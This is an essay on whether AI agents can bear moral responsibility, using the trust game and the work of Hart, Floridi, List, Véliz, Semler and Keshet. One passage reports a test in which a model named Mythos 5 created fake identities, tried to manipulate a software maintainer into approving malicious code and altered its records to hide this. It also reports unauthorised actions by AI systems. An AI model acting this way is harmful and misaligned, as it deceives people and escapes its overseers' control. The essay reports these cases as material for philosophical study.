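# Can artificial systems bear moral responsibility for the outcomes of cooperation and trust?

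## What it means to be responsible for a shared outcome

Someone is morally responsible for an act or its outcome if they deserve praise or blame for it. Philosophers have mostly studied cases of one person and one act. Cooperation and trust make responsibility harder to assign because the outcome depends on at least two parties, one of which can now be an AI system that buys, negotiates or writes software on someone's behalf. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the system itself could ever deserve praise or blame for the outcome. They disagree partly because "responsible" can describe several different relations between a party and an outcome.

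### The senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer retells in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts found him responsible for the deaths, and he is morally responsible for them too. Hart sorted these uses into role, cause, capacity and liability, and divided liability into legal and moral. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, has six senses, and Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, mention two philosophers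 who each drew up a different list of nine.

In Hart's story, nearly every sense of "responsible" applies to one man. In ordinary life, the senses often apply to different parties. Suppose John has just started work at a gym. He presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch, and it starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. The treadmill example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Suppose also that a manager was supposed to show John round but didn't bother, and that a company owns the gym.

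John and the motor both caused the fall. Even things that aren't agents can be causally responsible, and Hart's captain could sensibly claim that winter storms were responsible for the shipwreck. Whether John deserves blame is a separate question, since he had no idea what the button did. The manager touched nothing, yet she seems a better target for blame. Her position gave her a duty before anything went wrong (this is role-responsibility), and she neglected it even though she knew about the button.

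John remains answerable, which means that Mary can fairly demand his reasons, though "I thought it was the light" may be all he needs to say. The company is accountable, so it must explain what happened, put things right and perhaps bear a sanction, even if none of its directors did anything blameworthy. It may also be legally liable, with a duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. John therefore caused the broken arm, but the manager is to blame for it and the company pays.

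Accountability is the least settled of these words. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of it, and some philosophers, including Gary Watson, use it to mean something much closer to blame. Scholars of public administration do share a minimal picture, in which one party gives an account of its conduct and another questions it, passes judgment and may impose a penalty or a remedy. Cranefield and Oren want software to take part in this process. They imagine an earthquake-relief operation in which an operator asks a supply robot why it came late. The robot reports that a rescue robot was blocking the direct route, that it then met an obstacle missing from its map, and that it had not requested a new aerial survey because its rules allowed one only for older maps. The operator changes the rule. A machine could plainly give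 an account, answer questions and accept a correction, but it is much less clear what a penalty would amount to for a robot with nothing to lose.

### Control and knowledge

Blame traditionally requires that a person be able to direct her own behaviour (the control condition) and understand the considerations that bear on it (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition). *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces the thought behind these conditions through Hart back to Aristotle.

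On one reading, control means that the person could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked this reading in 1969 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* sets out. Jones is considering some action. Black wants him to do it and will interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he also seems responsible, because he acted on his own. Critics doubt that the example closes off every alternative, but many philosophers concluded from it that we should look at how the action actually came about.

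John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this into a theory of "guidance control". The action must come from a psychological process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. A hypnotised man fails this test because he would do the same thing whatever reasons he had against it. The process need not respond to every good reason, but it must respond in an intelligible pattern, so that if one reason is enough to stop the person, a stronger one is too. Some of the reasons it responds to must be moral.

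As a first approximation, the knowledge condition has four parts. To be directly to blame for Mary's injury, John must be aware of what he is doing (starting a treadmill with someone on it), its moral significance, its likely consequences, and some alternative, such as leaving the button alone. Philosophers dispute each part. They disagree, for example, about whether John must believe that the act is wrong or only that it will hurt Mary, and whether he must foresee a broken arm or only that somebody might get hurt. Neil Levy holds that a person deserves blame only if she believed she had alternatives, and Carolina Sartorio denies this. The required awareness also need not amount to knowledge. A man who puts arsenic in his wife's tea is no less guilty because he bought it from a notorious liar and had poor grounds for believing it was arsenic.

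Ignorance does not always excuse. If John ignored a sign above the button that read "Caution: activates treadmill", most philosophers would say that his ignorance was his own fault and that he is therefore to blame for the fall. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act". Michael Zimmerman and others respond that if blame requires awareness, John is to blame for ignoring the sign only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he didn't know, the blame must trace back to a still earlier lapse, and so on until we find one in which he knowingly did wrong. Such lapses may be rare, in which case much everyday blame is mistaken. Opponents reply with cases such as the babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems blameworthy even though the danger never crossed her mind. On their view, it can be enough that the information was stored in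 her memory or that she could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This dispute affects whether companies can be blamed for harm caused by software they released without finding out what it would do.

### Two games

Researchers who study cooperation and trust often use small games with money or points at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each decides separately whether to hand over a cap. A player scores 5 points for ending up with both caps, 3 for only the preferred cap, 1 for only the original cap and 0 for none. The table lists Bill's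 points first.

| | Rose gives (cooperates) | Rose keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives (cooperates) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Bill keeps (defects) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Rose and Bill each choose whether to give or keep. If Rose gives, Bill gets 5 by keeping and 3 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. So he keeps, she reasons the same way, and they get 1 each. If both had given, each would have got 3. The same happens with any payoffs ranked in the same order. Neither player could have secured the better result alone, which makes it hard to blame either of them for the worse one. When the same pair play many rounds, each can also use a move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

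In the trust game, players move in turn. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, gave two strangers $10 each. The first could send any part of this money to the second, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second then chose how much to return. Nobody could trace a decision to a person, and each pair played only once, so players had no reason to protect a reputation or fear punishment. A purely selfish second player returns nothing, and a first player who expects this sends nothing.

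According to EconPort's summary of *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, however, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and the average across all 32 was $5.16. Of the 28 second players whose partner had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the partner had sent. First players lost about 50 cents on average. A new group saw a report of these results before playing. Its first players sent hardly more but gained $1.10 on average, though the difference between the groups in the amount returned was statistically weak. Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour.

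In one round, the first player might send all 10, which becomes 30. If the second player returns 15, the first ends with 15 and the second with 25 (the remaining 15 plus the original 10), so both have gained. If the second player returns nothing, the first ends with 0 and the second with 40.

The second player in that case had control, since nobody forced him, and he knew what the first player stood to lose. It is less obvious that he did anything wrong, because the rules allowed him to keep the money and he had promised nothing. Blaming him requires a further moral claim, perhaps that one owes a fair return to a person who has made herself vulnerable for a joint gain. Many people would accept that claim, but it is not part of the game. Credit is difficult in a similar way, because returning 15 may not deserve much praise if it is merely decent.

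### When the second player is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools to do things such as search the web, run code, send messages or make payments. Most of today's agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and produces language. An agent's principal is the party it acts for. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a proposal to profile agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold to moral standards. Being called an "agent" does not make an AI system a moral agent, and neither would legal standing. A corporation, for example, can own property and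 sue in its own name, but philosophers still argue about whether it is a moral agent.

The question has become practical because agents now do things we would blame a person for doing. Fourie cites a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported unauthorised actions by their own systems. According to Fourie, nobody has attributed those actions to any particular party, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests.

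Suppose an artificial agent is the second player in the trust game. A company runs the agent for a customer, who keeps whatever the agent does not return. The first player sends 10, which is tripled to 30, and the agent returns nothing. There are five possible answers to the question of who is to blame.

- The agent made the move. It may even have produced a sentence to the effect that the first player expected something back. Whether that amounts to awareness, and whether the process behind the move gives it control, is exactly what philosophers dispute.
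- The customer gained from it. If she told the agent to keep everything, she meets both conditions, and the agent looks like her instrument. If she only typed "do well for me", she may never have imagined that a stranger would lose money.
- The deployer wrote the agent's standing instructions and chose to put it in that seat. If it told the agent to maximise the customer's balance, or skipped a test that would have shown the result, its position resembles that of the gym manager.
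- The developer shaped the model's general tendencies but may know nothing of this customer or this game. Its blame depends on the quarrel about foresight: is it enough to expect that somebody, somewhere, will lose out in some such way?
- Perhaps no one is to blame. Each party contributed something, and none of them had enough control and knowledge. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

If the fifth answer is right, nobody deserves blame, but the deployer might still be accountable to the first player for an explanation and liable to return her 10. Whether she trusted the agent or merely relied on it, as one relies on a vending machine, is a separate question.

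### What the evidence can reach

Only philosophical argument bears directly on whether the agent could deserve blame, and it rests on contested premises about what control and awareness are. Experiments mostly give evidence about the people around the machine. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people send depends significantly on whether they play with a simulated partner, which is a fact about the senders. Experiments in which people hand a decision to a machine can show whether they then allow outcomes that they would not have brought about themselves, which is evidence about the customer in the example. Tests in which AI agents play against each other give more direct evidence about the machine, because they can show whether its conduct changes when the reasons change, and responsiveness to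 reasons is one part of control.

Studies of blame ask people to read about a case and say who is at fault. If most of them name the artificial agent, that shows that people blame machines, which matters to a company that wants to reduce its own share of the blame, but it does not show that the machine deserves it. People can blame things that are not responsible, as a child does when she kicks the table she has bumped into. Followers of P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, would give ordinary reactions more weight, but they too think that resentment can be misplaced, as it is toward someone who injures us by accident.

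Real incidents provide evidence about accountability by showing who explained, apologised or paid. Statutes and court rulings settle liability, at least in one jurisdiction and until the law changes. A legislature could make AI systems liable, much as the law already lets people sue a corporation, without resolving the philosophical dispute over whether those systems can be morally responsible.

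## Philosophical arguments about whether a machine can be a responsible agent

AI systems are already agents on several accounts of agency, but philosophers disagree much more about whether they could be responsible agents. Some have held that an agent deserves blame only if it responds to moral reasons, others only if it can feel, only if it makes sense to resent or punish it, or only if it can commit itself to something. The AI agent that keeps all 30 in the trust game meets some of these conditions better than others.

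### Agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define agency very broadly. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if its state changes in response to a stimulus, autonomous if its state can change without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer has chosen to look at.

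Suppose the second player in the trust game is an AI agent that keeps notes between rounds. It returns 15 on Monday but nothing on Friday, after several partners have cheated it. Someone who watches only its moves may conclude that its rule has changed. But the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns input into output) are unchanged. So the agent is adaptable at the level of abstraction of its moves, but not at the level of its weights.

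Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold requires returning at least what the first player sent, an agent that keeps everything is evil, whatever went on inside it. They call this "mind-less morality" and extend it to animals and organisations.

Floridi and Sanders don't claim that an artificial moral agent is to blame for what it does. In their distinction, which Véliz (2021) quotes in *Moral zombies*, an agent is "accountable" for a good or an evil if it is the source of it, but "responsible" only if it also has the right intentional states. Their "accountability" is therefore close to causal responsibility and involves no duty to explain or repair anything. Véliz objects that a moral agent without responsibility makes no sense, because to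 identify someone as a moral agent just is to treat her as a proper target of praise and blame. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Floridi and Sanders give engineers a way to classify software by what it does, but they deliberately set aside whether it deserves praise or blame.

Daniel Dennett's test for agency relies on the "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires solely to predict what it will do. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) quotes his criterion that a thing is an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. A volcano fails the test because physics predicts it better, but current AI agents often pass. When Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code approved, assuming that it wanted the code approved would have helped an observer predict its behavior.

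Christian List thinks that such success is evidence of agency but does not constitute it. On his account, an agent must really have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, a person believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. List defends this realism first for companies. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and if they can't explain it otherwise, we have provisional grounds for thinking that firms really are agents. The same reasoning doesn't support treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent, since doing so doesn't improve any explanation. List thinks it does support treating sophisticated AI systems as agents, and he even suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

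List then moves from agency to responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law didn't seem to hold anyone responsible enough. Philosophers of group agency say that we should have blamed the company itself. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) had argued that some organised groups bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to their members' responsibility. He now argues that an AI system might, under certain conditions, bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to its makers'. Similarly, parents do a great deal to shape their children, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what those children do as adults.

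The comparison with companies supports the claim that AI systems can be agents better than the claim that they can be responsible. A company considers whether a practice is wrong through its people, some of whom may feel ashamed. List accepts that people make up a company but only design and operate an AI system. Semler (2025) notes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that someone who thinks responsibility requires consciousness can point out that companies contain many conscious people. Companies also have assets to seize and permits to revoke, which AI agents usually lack.

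Some philosophers deny that companies are responsible. Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie describes, holds that only individual persons literally have intentions, because only they have conscious minds. On his view, we can only speak as if companies had intentions. A follower of Velasquez could accept List's parallel between companies and machines and conclude that neither are to blame for anything.

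List doesn't think being an agent is enough to make something a moral agent. He wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some party has arranged to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022) replies in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* that demanding moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

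### Responding to moral reasons

Fischer and Ravizza argue that for an agent to be responsible for an act, the process behind it must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons. Neither requirement mentions consciousness, so their theory seems to allow that a machine could be responsible.

Jen Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a quick path home on which he would injure a bystander, or a slower one on which he would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that the bystander would get hurt, treat the injury as counting against the quick path, and be able to act accordingly, so that he would have chosen differently had the reasons been different. Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another, as when a person knows that pain matters but is bad at recognizing it in someone's face.

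Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms have no such responsiveness. Her example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality US colleges by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. The software can't ask itself whether it should prey on them, and it can't quit and find more ethical work. She says you can reprogram an algorithm, but you can't persuade it with good reasons.

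That was a fair description of most software in 2021, but it no longer fits AI agents built on LLMs. These agents often change what they are doing when a user objects, and developers train models to refuse some requests, including requests to exploit people. But Véliz also makes a point that doesn't depend on the state of the technology. A robot might offer to carry your groceries whenever it detects that you are struggling. In her view, your struggling only triggers an instruction and is not a *reason* for the robot to help.

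Fischer and Ravizza judge whether an agent responds to reasons by its pattern of conduct across cases. In the trust game, we might tell the agent that the first player needs the money for rent, that she stole it, or that the "player" is a test account with no person behind it. The agent shows the pattern their theory requires if it returns more in the first case and less in the others, and makes similar adjustments for reasons quite unlike those in its training. It doesn't show that pattern if the order of the facts affects its conduct as much as the facts themselves do. The evidence so far is unfavorable to LLMs. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) cites a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that found amplified cognitive biases in LLMs' moral decisions. But people are biased too, and Fischer and Ravizza never required anyone to respond to every good reason.

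The other half of the theory may be harder for a machine to satisfy. Fischer and Ravizza think a person makes a process her own partly by coming to see herself as an agent and as a fair target for other people's reactions. An AI agent's tendencies come from its developer, and its deployer's standing instructions can redirect many of them. An agent that keeps everything because a customer typed "keep everything" looks less like a dishonest employee than like the hypnotised man. Upbringing also gives us values we did not choose, but a single sentence from a stranger does not usually replace them.

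### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that is physically and behaviourally just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, who give to charity, betray their friends and apologise afterwards, all without feeling anything. She argues that they could not be moral agents, and that neither could algorithms, which resemble us only in some of their functions.

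Véliz argues that a moral reason matters to the person who acts on it, and that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Since it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason she gave. An unfeeling AI's "values" would at best be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She doesn't require that we have felt the exact pain we respond to. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is like in general.

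Véliz's condition is sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. She admits that she can't prove that algorithms lack it, just as she can't prove that rocks do. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel, and suspects that feeling may require a biological body.

Semler takes the opposite side. She imagines a team of philosophers and engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent but have no way to make it conscious. She goes through what the robot would need and argues that none of it requires consciousness.

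A responsible machine would need to act on beliefs, desires and intentions. But believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and neither does wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. The machine would also need moral concepts, including the concept of pain. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing pain is wrong. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels. Finally, it would need to understand why things are wrong. Semler takes a list of the abilities this involves from Alison Hills, including following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a new but similar case. These abilities all involve reasoning, and Semler sees no need for feeling in any of them.

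Semler disputes Véliz's claim that some acquaintance with pain is needed, arguing that it seems to help very little. Having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise them for thinking it does. We also understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

These examples are weaker than they look, because all the people in them can feel. When we worry about the octopus, we may well be extrapolating badly from our own pain, as Véliz would say. Semler concedes this and calls her claim partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She makes a stronger case when she asks what experiencing pain would add for a being that already knew everything else about it. Véliz, following Hume, answers that it adds motivation, because beliefs alone don't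 move anyone to act. Semler replies that a desire for others to be well off could move an agent without feeling like anything. That reply works only if a state that feels like nothing can count as caring, which Véliz denies.

Véliz and Semler could agree on every detail of the zombie's behaviour and inner workings and still disagree about whether to blame it. No experiment would settle the disagreement, because they differ over what blame requires. It matters a great deal in practice because, if Véliz is right, even many years of flawless conduct would not show that a machine was responsible. We would first need a way to detect sentience, which Semler's view does not require.

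Neither view gives much support to treating present systems as moral agents. Semler excludes simple chatbots and expects that genuine artificial moral agents are a long way off. *Are current AIs moral agents?* rejects Véliz's sentience condition but still concludes that current AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot bear responsibility on any of three standard accounts of it.

Véliz also warns that if we blame algorithms, the people who designed, commissioned and deployed them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about how we talk, but it doesn't show that the machine is blameless. Blaming one party doesn't excuse another. When a manager orders a fraud and an employee carries it out, we blame them both.

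### Resentment and punishment

For Strawson, resentment is a response to ill will or indifference. Toward a small child, or someone in the grip of a delusion, we tend to suspend it and take what he called an "objective" attitude, in which we manage, treat or teach them. The right attitude toward the agent that kept the money depends on whether its conduct expressed any will toward the first player. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that it couldn't, and then asks what blame is for. Philosophers have given many answers, some of which exclude machines more than others.

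Some philosophers think that blame is a message that calls for a response. According to Miranda Fricker, it aims at remorse, a painful recognition of the wrong one has done. An AI agent can generate an apology and return more in the next round, and it may keep doing so if it stores a note. That is a response of a sort, but it isn't remorse if the agent feels nothing. Others, such as Angela Smith, think that we blame people to protest against the moral claim implicit in what they did, and that we want either the wrongdoer or the wider community to acknowledge the protest. The community could do this even if the machine couldn't, but we would still have to suppose that the agent's move implied a claim, for instance that the first player doesn't matter.

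Dennett's account leaves more room for machines to be responsible. He thinks we hold people responsible because it works. Threats of punishment deter anyone who is even roughly rational, and people who behave well get the benefits of living with others who do. An AI agent could in principle be responsible in this sense if the prospect of losing something made it behave better. We need threats because we can't rewrite each other's characters, but a developer can retrain a model, so there might not be much point in holding it responsible. However, someone playing against another person's agent can't retrain it, and might benefit a lot from a reputation system that shut out agents that cheat.

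Opponents say that none of this would be real punishment. The paper *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since losing freedom punishes only someone who values it.

Whether an unfeeling machine can be punished depends on what punishment is for. If the purpose is to make the wrongdoer suffer, the machine can't be punished. Deterrence requires only that the agent's conduct depend on what it stands to lose, and compensation requires only that it have something to pay with. It is also unclear whether a being must be punishable to be blameworthy. A thief who doesn't mind prison is no less guilty, and neither is a murderer who dies before anyone catches him. Someone who thinks blame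 requires the capacity to be punished can reply that these people could at least have suffered. Semler responds by separating whether an agent deserves praise or blame from how it should be treated. Praising an unfeeling agent to make it happy would be pointless, but the agent might still be praiseworthy.

Derk Pereboom defines a demanding kind of responsibility called "basic desert". A person who has it deserves blame for an act simply because she did it and understood its moral status, whether or not blaming her does any good. Pereboom and several other philosophers doubt that anyone has it. Gogoshin uses their doubts to argue that AI systems don't create a new problem. If the sceptics are right, the agent in the trust game doesn't deserve blame in this sense, and neither do its customer, deployer or developer.

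### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, presented a direct argument that LLMs are not morally responsible at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. His argument concerns systems built on the transformer, the architecture behind most LLMs.

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute actions to itself.
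3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack this free will.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the claim about commitment by contrasting a deliberate liar with someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure. The liar has committed himself to a course of action, however bad, and can be asked to justify or renounce it. The seizure expresses no such commitment. This seems right about the two cases, but carelessness is harder to explain this way. The babysitter who forgets about the allergy hasn't committed herself to serving the wrong food. Keshet could say that she had committed herself to looking after the child and failed to do so, but then her responsibility would depend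 on a standing commitment rather than one that her act expresses.

"Intentionality" means being about something. If you look out of the window and think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about a dog, and it means something to you. If there is no dog, you are mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C seems to be about something only because people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer is merely broken. Keshet calls your kind of intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Self-attribution is a further ability. For example, someone who breaks a promise can later see that she broke it, and can own up to that or disown it.

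The argument depends heavily on this second premise, which most philosophers who defend machine agency will reject. The companies in List's argument would probably not meet its requirement. Dennett denied that even people have intrinsic intentionality, because he thought our meanings derive from natural selection much as a machine's derive from its designers. Keshet doesn't think intrinsic intentionality has to be non-physical, so he hasn't ruled out every possible machine.

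The conclusion follows without the premise about free will, which is there to answer people who think that an LLM chooses because it could have produced something else. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the agent in the trust game gives "return" a probability of 0.6 and "keep" 0.4, it will keep the money in about four out of ten runs. It would be odd to say that it freely decided to cheat in those runs, and Keshet is right that producing an output at random doesn't make the agent its author.

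But the random draw doesn't count against authorship either. Developers can switch it off so that the system always takes the most likely token, and the agent will return the money every time. Nobody would think this made it more or less responsible. The title of Keshet's paper is true, but it leaves open whether a system that samples might be responsible for some other reason.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, which Keshet defends in several ways. He cites John Searle's claim that following rules for manipulating symbols is never enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad's problem of how symbols could get meaning if they connect only to other symbols. Models that also take in images or sound are some improvement, but he points to studies in which text dominates their output and they describe things that aren't there. He also says that each output comes from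 a computation with no self-reference, and that a model has no unified perspective from which it could endorse one output and disown another. He extends the argument to reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps and may compare several candidate answers. He says they select an answer because it is likely or frequent or scores well, not because they recognise a reason for it.

One of the four objections Keshet takes up in an appendix appeals to the intentional stance. He replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. List would agree that successful prediction doesn't prove the system has beliefs, but he would count it as evidence, and Keshet doesn't say why it isn't.

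Functionalists object that mental states are defined by their causal roles, so anything with the right organisation has them. Keshet answers that equivalent input and output don't establish meaning or ownership. This mostly fails to address the objection, because functionalists care about how a system's internal states cause one another, and two systems can match in input and output while differing inside. He also says that functional organisation can't be sufficient without "intrinsic significance", but that is the point in dispute.

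Compatibilists, who hold that free will is consistent with determinism, might say that a machine needs only to respond to reasons in the right way to be responsible. Keshet accepts this standard but says that transformers don't meet it, because statistical correlations govern what they do. I don't think that rules out responding to reasons, since a neuroscientist could describe a person's brain without mentioning reasons, even though the person responds to them.

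 Fischer and Ravizza's question is whether conduct varies with the reasons, and researchers have to answer it by testing the systems.

The last objection is that LLMs produce sophisticated moral reasoning. Keshet replies that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. If a user shows the model both answers and asks it to reconcile them, it will probably produce something sensible. The more serious problem is that this new answer won't carry over to the next conversation unless something stores it, so it is hard to see how the model could be committed to it.

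### Models that learn from their own outputs

Keshet describes training as next-token prediction on human text. At each position, the model receives the actual preceding words rather than its own guesses and learns to predict what comes next. "Sampling is not used during training", he writes. He infers that the model's competence comes from patterns in language and not from any grasp of meaning.

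This is accurate for the first stage of training. Developers usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers by sampling and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts their ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. To train an agent for the trust game, a developer could have it play thousands of rounds and reward it whenever its partner was willing to play again. Sampling is essential because the model learns from its own actions.

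Some of what Keshet says therefore doesn't fit these models, which do learn from their own outputs. The score for a mathematical answer can depend on whether the answer is correct, and the score for a program on what happens when it runs, so training no longer reflects only the regularities of human language. This also weakens the claim that the model's symbols connect only to other symbols, though running a program is far from the bodily experience Harnad had in mind.

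Reinforcement learning doesn't supply commitments, however. Someone else chooses the score, and the score changes the model even if the model doesn't care about it or represent it. An agent that learned to return money because returning scored well may have no regard for the first player. Kant's shopkeeper similarly gives honest change because it is good for business, but he is still a responsible agent, though he earns no moral credit. A bad or shallow motive therefore can't disqualify the machine, and Keshet has to argue instead that it has no motives of its own.

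His denial of self-reference also looks too strong. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reviews experiments in which models could predict some of their own behaviour, partly recognise text they had written, and describe tendencies that researchers had trained into them. In one experiment, Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity, and the model's reports about itself sometimes reflected it, though very unreliably.

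Fenoglio nevertheless agrees with Keshet that LLMs undertake no commitments, and his reason doesn't depend on how developers train them. On his view, making a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your standing. No ability is enough to put a system in that position, so a more capable model would be no closer to it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position. If they could, whether it could make commitments would depend partly on what people decided.

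Keshet's conclusion may still be right, but his account of training does little to support it. Searle meant his argument to apply to any computer program, however it was trained, so readers who accept it don't need the details about next-token prediction. Those who reject it would want evidence about what models can do once all their training is done, including the part Keshet leaves out.

### What new facts could settle

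If researchers found convincing evidence that an AI agent felt pain, Véliz's main objection would no longer apply, although she could still ask whether the agent governed itself. Fenoglio's objection would still apply, because a being can suffer, as many animals do, without having any standing to make commitments.

Suppose an agent showed no sign of feeling but kept its promises for months, noticed when it had broken one, made amends, and changed its mind only when someone gave it a good reason. It would meet most of Semler's conditions, and Dennett could see a use for holding it responsible. It would largely pass Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness, though it would remain doubtful whether it met their ownership condition. Véliz would still deny that it was responsible. It is hard to say what Keshet would conclude, because he gives no test that separates an agent that owns its commitments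 from one that behaves in every respect as if it did.

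## Philosophical arguments about social intentions and trust in machines

If you have agreed to do something with another person, or you trust her, she can wrong you by letting you down. An AI system could wrong you in this way only if you could act jointly with it or properly trust it. Philosophers usually discuss joint action and trust separately, and machines could meet the conditions of some accounts more easily than others.

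### What makes an action joint

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* borrows an example from John Searle. People are sitting around a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Now suppose the same people are dancers who make the same movements as part of a performance. An onlooker might see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle concluded that the difference lies in what they intend, since each dancer means to run as part of *our* performing the piece.

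An intention to do something together with others is a social intention, because its content involves other agents. Searle thinks one person can have such an intention alone. If I push your stalled car believing that you are pushing too, I intend that we push it, even if you are only stretching your calves. On this view, a person can intend to write a report with an AI agent, whatever the agent is like. Sharing the intention requires more, and Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert disagree about what it requires.

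### Bratman's conditions

Bratman explains shared intention in terms of the ordinary plans of individuals. Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out the conditions Bratman gives in his 2014 book. They are easiest to follow using the example of two people painting a house.

- Each intends that they paint the house, and that they do so because both of them intend it. Each also intends that their detailed plans mesh. If one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple, the plans don't mesh. Nor is it enough for the plans to fit by luck, since each painter must be disposed to adjust if they stop fitting.
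- Each believes that they will succeed if both keep their intentions, and that each intention depends on the other.
- The intentions really do depend on each other, so that each painter would give up the joint project if the other did. Bratman calls this interdependence in persistence.
- All of this is common knowledge. Both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.
- The shared intention leads to a painted house because each keeps responding to what the other is doing.

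Bratman says the first four conditions are enough for a shared intention, and that adding the last one is enough for acting together. He doesn't say that they are all necessary. In Ludwig's example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each but misunderstand where Jake is to start. Their plans don't fully mesh, yet they paint the house together. But a partial mesh isn't always enough. Two mafiosi have each been told to kidnap the other and take him to New York, and each knows the other's plan. Their plans fit perfectly until they reach a deserted parking lot, but they don't share an intention to go to New York.

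### Gilbert's joint commitment

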